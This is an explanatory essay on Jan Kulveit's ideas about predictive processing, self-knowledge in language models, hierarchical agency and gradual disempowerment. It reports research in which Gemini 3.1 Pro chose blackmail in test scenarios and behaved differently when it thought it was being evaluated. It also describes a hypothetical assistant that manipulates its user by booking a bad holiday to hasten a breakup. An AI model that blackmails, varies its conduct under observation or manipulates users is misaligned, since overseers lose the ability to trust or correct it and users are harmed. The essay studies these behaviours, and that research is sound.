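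The correct answer had to come from the same computation that produced the training signal. Each update changes the weights, so an answer stored earlier would describe an older version of the model, which could learn it only by guessing from the surrounding words. With this live feedback, the models learned to answer most kinds of question. They mostly reported the new routing, not the old one, after training had changed it. When rounding errors decided between two nearly tied experts, the models named one of the two but could only guess which one had been chosen.

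What the models learned carried over a little to other behavior. They made fewer claims that would only make sense for a creature with a body, did slightly better on introspective questions about hypothetical sentences, and may have become more aware of evaluations. Their honesty hardly changed. These results support Kulveit and colleagues' general point that current feedback about oneself builds self-knowledge. But Geiping gave the models readings of their own internals, whereas the 2023 argument was about watching one's actions change the world, so the experiment does not show that acting is what builds self-knowledge.

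Models seem to know much less about their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve model configurations how they would behave in nine evaluations, for instance how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with its predictions for capable AI agents in general (0.28) and with the average of other models' self-predictions (0.35). On some of the tests, nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions. Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

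Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour helped it predict that behaviour but also changed it, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before fine-tuning. The gains did not transfer broadly. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. This could be the wishful thinking that Kulveit expects wherever goals and expectations share a mechanism. A simpler explanation is that training a model to describe itself as harmless would also produce this gap.

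Other experiments give more support to the idea that models have self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* discusses earlier work in which models fine-tuned to predict their own choices did so better than other models fine-tuned on the same task. It interprets this advantage as the result of the predictor having the same learned concepts as the model it predicts, which need not involve introspection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, concludes that models can have privileged access to themselves on some tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

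### Where would a predictor's goals come from?

Pezzulo and his colleagues hold that acting does more for living things than improve their models of the world. In their view, purposeful contact with the world gives living things a core understanding on which later knowledge rests, and a sense that things matter to them. If text alone can produce rich world models, the claim about understanding is weaker. The claim about mattering is harder to answer, because pre-training supplies no fixed priors.

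Kulveit told Filan that fine-tuning is a "way more shallow" substitute for the fixed priors that people start with. Those priors stay in the background whenever a person imagines a possible future. A language model first learns a picture of the world, which the developers then try to patch.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing a single direction linked to refusals from the activity of Gemma3-27B raised its detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, and this denial was easy to remove. The ability to detect injections, which post-training had also produced, survived the removal. Fine-tuning can evidently produce both superficial habits and more robust mechanisms, though neither is yet a goal.

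*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July 2026, tries to do without the concept of reward. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". The belief that the sun will rise is not a goal, because the predictor's actions don't affect whether it is true.

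The post's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team had tested in contrived ethical scenarios. Gemini often recognised that a scenario was artificial and misbehaved anyway. It tended to behave well when it thought the scenario was a trap, and was more likely to misbehave when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation. In one case it noted that it was in a safety sandbox, that it had blackmail material, and that blackmail fitted the scenario perfectly. According to the post, a system with stable preferences would not vary like this, whereas a predictor continues whatever story seems most coherent.

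That reading is reasonable, but a model that had learned through rewards to do what the task-setter seems to want would vary in the same way. So would a model that fits the persona account, in which pre-training teaches the model many characters and later training selects the assistant from among them. Anthropic has described a version of this account and credits the idea to earlier writers, including janus.

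The author acknowledges that the definition of a goal also has a gap. Someone who starts training for an Olympic medal does not expect to win one. For such cases, the author proposes a bias so strong that other beliefs adapt to it, including beliefs about diet and exercise. This bias is a fixed prior, and it is still unclear where a language model would get one.

Filan asked why not simply describe all this as reinforcement learning. Kulveit answered that reinforcement learning makes it harder to think about pre-training, which has no reward. He granted that one could describe a language model as self-supervised learning with reinforcement learning on top. That is close to a literal description of what developers do, and it fits most of the results above without appealing to free energy. But it did not predict those results in detail either. For example, nobody would have deduced from it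 that a model learns to detect injections from preference pairs but not from example answers.

An experiment could separate the effect of the loop between action and perception from the effect of assistant training. Developers would keep training a base model only to predict text, using ordinary text mixed with a growing share of the model's own output, without scores, preferred answers or a special turn for an assistant. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that such a model should increasingly recognise itself. If it did not, the self-recognition in current models would come more from assistant training than from the loop. None of the studies above included this experiment.

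## What is hierarchical agency, and can it be put into mathematics?

Kulveit was interested in agents made of smaller agents before he wrote about language models. In his 2018 essay *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, his best guess about human motivation is that the brain runs many subprograms, each with a fixed prior about one thing. One may track hunger, and another may track social status, which takes a lot more computation. What the person does depends on how these parts interact.

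In this model, beliefs and goals can't be cleanly separated, because a goal affects the world only through the predictions around it. Kulveit gives the example of someone who strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who may act in ways that bring the failure about because this too reduces prediction error. An AI that inferred goals from behaviour might conclude that the person wanted to fail.

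The person as a whole may not maximise anything either. Kulveit compares the mind to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, but the sequence of outcomes the players produce together generally doesn't maximise any such function.

A commenter replied that the point about multiple agents doesn't need predictive processing. That seems right, since people can want conflicting things whether or not their brains minimise prediction error. The problems below therefore don't depend on Friston's account of the brain.

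### Which part should an AI align with?

The essay distinguishes four things that "aligned with a human" could mean:

1. The AI goes by what the person's mind outputs, such as approval, without asking questions. Only the result of the internal conflict gets a say.
2. The AI also asks questions. Carefully chosen questions can bring out different parts, which gives the AI a lot of room to manipulate the person.
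3. The AI learns the whole system, including how the parts settle their conflicts, for instance with a large network trained on human data. As this model gets more powerful, some parts may grow faster than others.
4. The AI tries to do what the person wants it to do. This leaves the AI to work out what that means, and there may be more than one stable answer.

The first two can merge, because an AI that learns from approval can act in order to provoke a particular reaction.

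In 2022 the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group described the difficulty with a toy model, which Kulveit and Hadshar developed a year later in *The self-unalignment problem*. In the model, the parts of a person or group have different wants but share a model of the world, and an aggregation rule turns their wants into actions. If the parts want conflicting things, the person or group is self-unaligned. "What the human wants" could then mean what the rule outputs, what the parts want, or what some better rule would output.

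The numbers in this example are invented. A person has three parts, which value three options as follows:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Part 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Part 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 13 |

If the first part decides alone, the person picks A. A majority vote picks B, and the highest total picks C. An AI could therefore know all nine numbers and still not know what the person wants. Requiring Pareto optimality wouldn't help, because it rules out an option only if another is better for some part and worse for none, and all three options pass that test. The total also depends on how much weight each part gets. If the first part's numbers were doubled, A would win with 20, against 17 for C and 11 for B.

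Kulveit and Hadshar think existing proposals implicitly pick one of the readings. If an assistant follows the output of the aggregation rule and its user asks for help to be more productive at work, it could make the user stop caring about friends, sport and art. Suppose instead that the assistant serves the parts as it understands them, and the user asks for a holiday destination for two. It might conclude that the user would leave their partner after years of reflection, so it might book somewhere horrible to hasten the breakup.

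The 2022 announcement adds that an apparently aligned AI may gain an incentive to make people more self-aligned. If the AI persuaded the first part in the table to value A at 0 and B at 10, all three rules would pick B, but the conflict would be gone mostly because the AI had removed one side of it.

Andrew Critch proved that when a machine serves several players with different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy tends over time to favour the player whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Kulveit and Hadshar call this "somewhat cruel". A part of an agent whose values take a lot of computation has less left for modelling the world, so it would lose influence for a reason unrelated to the worth of its values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is that an AI should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Kulveit and Hadshar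 view it more favourably because it addresses the right problem, though it has no equations.

The commenter on the 2018 essay was less worried, and thought that aligning an AI with a collection of agents is not too hard if you can find a fair way to divide utility between them. But finding that fair division is the whole problem in the table.

### Agents made of agents

Hierarchical agency concerns agents made up of other agents, and the problem is the same at any scale, whether the whole is a company made up of employees, a social movement made up of followers, or perhaps a mind made up of drives. Kulveit calls something an agent if ascribing beliefs and desires to it gives a short and efficient description. Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat. A superagent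 is an agent that has other agents, called subagents, as parts. An ant colony is probably a superagent, but a crowd in a shopping mall probably isn't.

Kulveit set this out in November 2024 in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the language model Claude, after several drafts of an ordinary introduction had stalled. He admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what makes something a real superagent. A superagent need not be powerful, and he gives a university's Tea Appreciation Society as an example of a weak one.

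One commenter denied that the human mind belongs on the list, arguing that the idea is much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists and that describing a mind as several agents isn't very useful. Kulveit had said only that he expects the first human-level AI to be "reasonably modelled" as a composite, about as well as a single human mind can be. His own test is whether the composite description gives better predictions for its length, and he doesn't show that it does for minds. The case is easier to make for companies and states because their parts are clearly agents.

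Under the intentional stance, a layer of a network counts as an agent only if ascribing goals to it makes it easier to predict. A commenter on the 2022 announcement observed that one can draw a boundary around each layer of a three-layer network and call it three agents passing messages, without changing how the network learns. If drawing boundaries were enough to create agents, every system would contain as many agents as one liked.

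A good formalism, according to Kulveit, has to meet three requirements:

- It uses the same type of object at every level. If agents vote and the result is a contract, the contract is not an agent, and the theory cannot continue upwards from there.
- It can express real situations, including conflicts between levels and superagents that gain agency at the expense of their subagents.
- Its objects have something like goals and beliefs.

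Cults are Kulveit's main test case. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a new member values an evening with friends at 8 and an evening of recruiting at 2, while the cult values them at 0 and 10. After a year of indoctrination, the member also values them at 0 and 10. The two utility functions now match, and the member gets 10 instead of 2 from an evening of recruiting. By this measure, everybody is better off. Asking the member wouldn't reveal a problem either, since cult members largely approve of what they are doing. Kulveit told Filan that they have still lost agency to the cult, and that it sometimes makes sense to model them as slightly robotic people carrying out its strategy. Utility functions miss this because they describe what the member wants now, but not who changed those wants or whether the member could still change them back.

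The transfer can also go the other way, with so much agency moving down that the superagent falls apart. In a good family, both the family and its members gain. Kulveit would like a theory precise enough to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

### What existing mathematics leaves out

Game theory is good at describing relations between agents on the same level, which ACS calls horizontal relations in its announcement. The group wants a "vertical game theory" for relations between levels. A commenter pointed out that organisational economics already contains plenty of game theory about firms and their employees, though it has found few simple solutions. ACS does acknowledge in the announcement that economics and several other fields have partial answers.

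Social choice theory covers the upward direction, from individuals to the group, by studying how to combine individual preferences. It takes the individuals as given, so it can't easily express what it means for a company to want more loyal employees. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames formalize the division of a world into an agent and its environment, but their objects have no goals.

Market models come closest to capturing hierarchical agency, because traders affect prices and are influenced by them in turn. But a trader in these models can only place orders, whereas real people also give advice, make side deals and sabotage themselves. Parts of the larger agent that have little computing power can also be outcompeted. Filan noted that one model of this kind avoids this problem by giving every bidder an allowance, so that even an agent that has lost a million times can bid again.

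Active inference appeals to Kulveit because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs, and because predictions flow both up and down between levels. A company could believe that its employees are loyal and act to make that true. He is hopeful about this kind of mathematics as a starting point, but told Filan that "I would not claim we are there yet". Bennett (2024) also suspects that active inference is only part of the answer. Living things adapt at every scale, from cells to ecosystems, and delegate control to lower levels, which may help explain why they need less data and energy than current AI.

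Kulveit's first requirement does not assume that agents follow the same rules at every scale. Game theory similarly treats both a person and a state as players without assuming that they behave alike. A commenter thinking of physics had warned that the rules can change completely between small and large scales, as they do in cellular automata, grids of simple cells whose overall patterns are hard to predict from the cells. The more serious risk is that a theory general enough for both biological cells and states will predict very little about either.

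Another commenter worried that alignment researchers rely too heavily on mathematics, given that economists and psychologists combine many partial tools. Kulveit answered that some of the results have to serve as training objectives. Developers can train a model to minimise a KL divergence, or they can tell it in words to make what it reads less surprising. The verbal instruction depends on the model's concept of surprise, which may drift under heavy training.

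### Formal attempts since 2024

The group's own progress has mostly been on agents with limited reasoning power. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), which Kulveit co-authored, defines agents that minimise the divergence between what they believe will happen and what they prefer, and then defines equilibria between these agents. The agents can differ in rationality and have wrong models of the world. The paper is relevant to one of Kulveit's questions, whether a balance between parts survives when the parts get smarter, but it mainly concerns horizontal interactions between agents.

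*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) addresses the vertical one. Richard Ngo left OpenAI to do independent research, including a search for a theory of agency that applies at every scale. He prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical", because a theory with three layers doing different jobs would be hierarchical but not scale-free.

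In their model, an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, which serves as both its forecast and its preference. To combine agents, one multiplies their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β add up to 1, and Z ensures that the probabilities also add up to 1. The composite is therefore a probability distribution too, so it can be part of a larger composite. An agent's welfare is the average of ln Pᵢ(o) over a set of outcomes. Joining is worthwhile for the agent if this average is higher over the outcomes the composite would produce than over those the agent would produce alone.

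Take two drives with equal weights and three drinks (the paper doesn't use this example):

| | Tea | Coffee | Water | Welfare of each drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First drive alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Second drive alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.375 |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |
| Plain average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |

Both drives gain from the logarithmic pool because it favours the drink they agree on. Both lose from the plain average, and Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. The same is true of logarithmic pooling when two distinct agents face only two outcomes. If tea and coffee are the only options and one drive gives tea 90% and the other 70%, the pool gives it 82%, which is better for the second drive and worse for the first. With three or more outcomes, everyone can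 gain, but they don't always. If the drives above gave tea only 50%, and one split the rest 45 to 5 and the other 5 to 45, each one's welfare would fall from −0.856 to −1.145. For some collections of agents, no choice of positive weights makes everyone better off.

Lee and colleagues also apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", in which strengthening a benevolent persona in a language model also strengthens its antagonistic counterpart. They prove that, for small changes, bringing out the antagonistic persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the benevolent one.

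This meets Kulveit's first and third requirements better than the older formalisms do. But it fails the cult test, because once indoctrination has given the member the cult's distribution, the pooled distribution is identical to both, and by the theory's measure nobody has lost anything. The model describes a single moment, so it takes the parts' preferences as given. It also merges forecasts and wishes again, which Champion and colleagues had kept separate. In the model, a drive that gives tea 90% is better off when tea becomes more certain, even if it liked having coffee now and then.

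Two papers from 2026 assign an energy to each coalition of agents. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* uses the Harsanyi dividend, a measure from game theory of what a group achieves beyond its smaller subgroups. If two agents are worth 3 and 4 alone and 10 together, the dividend of the pair is 3. A positive dividend lowers the collective free energy, and a negative one raises it. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* makes the energy depend on precision, the confidence that agents place in their predictions. This could help determine when a group is worth forming. However, a coalition in this construction has an energy rather than beliefs and goals, so it is not yet the same type of agent as its members.

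A reviewer of Kulveit's post on LessWrong was not entirely convinced by the hierarchical framing, but agreed that it matters when a group of agents counts as one agent. A good answer might let alignment researchers treat a human as a single agent after all. The reviewer sketched a toy model in which a decision shows intent if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it the uniquely best choice. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. A single player who flips can have intent, because the player may believe that the opponent would anticipate a definite choice. If both players flip, however, the pair has no collective intent, because the flips produce all four results at random and the pair could always do at least as well by choosing the result it likes best. If both make definite choices, the pair can have intent. This definition is more precise than the intentional stance,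 but it does not yet cover a group that changes what its members want.

### When institutions need people less

Among superagents, Kulveit worries most about states and companies. He told Filan that companies already run partly on human thinking and partly on spreadsheets, and that they could gradually move more of their thinking onto AI while remaining the same agents. He thinks much of their decent treatment of people is instrumental, because they need human brains and people have bargaining power. If AI did the thinking, they would have less reason to treat people well.

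His analogy is the resource curse, in which a state that gets its income from oil or diamonds depends less on its citizens and tends to be less democratic. Filan brought up Norway and Australia, which are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit replied that such countries usually had decent institutions first, and that he was claiming only a correlation. This is mildly reassuring, since many countries will also have decent institutions before AI does most of their work, but AI could replace the teachers, soldiers and tax officials that Norway still needed after it found oil.

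Kulveit and colleagues took up the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that incremental AI development could pose an existential risk without a sudden takeover. The paper notes that this is close to a scenario by Critch and Stuart Russell, in which competition pushes companies to automate internally and to prefer trading with other automated companies, until the economy can sustain itself without people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to such gradual scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI.

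Ordinary bargaining power explains most of this, so none of it requires a theory of hierarchical agency. The theory would matter for the remedy, because someone would have to specify what it means for a state to remain good to citizens it no longer needs. The cult example shows why it is not enough for the citizens to be satisfied.

### Is this the hard part?

Yudkowsky objected to the group's announcement in 2022. He thought the skills needed to build an AI that doesn't kill everyone have almost nothing in common with those needed for politics or for relations inside a lab. In his view, people were turning to the easier problems because nobody had a plan for the hard one, and then drawing diagrams that made the two look connected.

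Kulveit answered that their real disagreement was about continuity. Yudkowsky, he wrote, imagines a sharp line between AI too weak to help and AI strong enough to kill, after which one system determines the outcome. Kulveit expects a smoother path, with the most powerful system remaining weaker than the rest of the world combined for a long time. He therefore expects politics to become strange well before AI becomes overwhelming, and many AI systems to have to keep one another in check. The group studies that situation in the third strand of its agenda, on ecosystems of AI services. He conceded that with Yudkowsky's assumptions he would be much more pessimistic about his own work.

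Two other readers doubted that continuity was the crux. One had reacted to the announcement much as Yudkowsky did and saw no connection to continuity. The other said that Kulveit had bundled separate claims. For example, one can accept that AI will develop slowly but reject the claim that some models will be safe yet strong enough to help with alignment. Kulveit replied with a list of questions he thought linked continuity to the rest, such as whether AI systems inside the labs will do much of the alignment work.

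Self-unalignment depends less on who is right than the rest of the agenda does, because a single AI with a single user would have to deal with that user's conflicting wants even if it arrived suddenly. Yudkowsky could reply that this hardly matters while nobody knows how to make a powerful AI pursue any chosen goal. The toy model doesn't address that problem, because it assumes an alignment method that already works.
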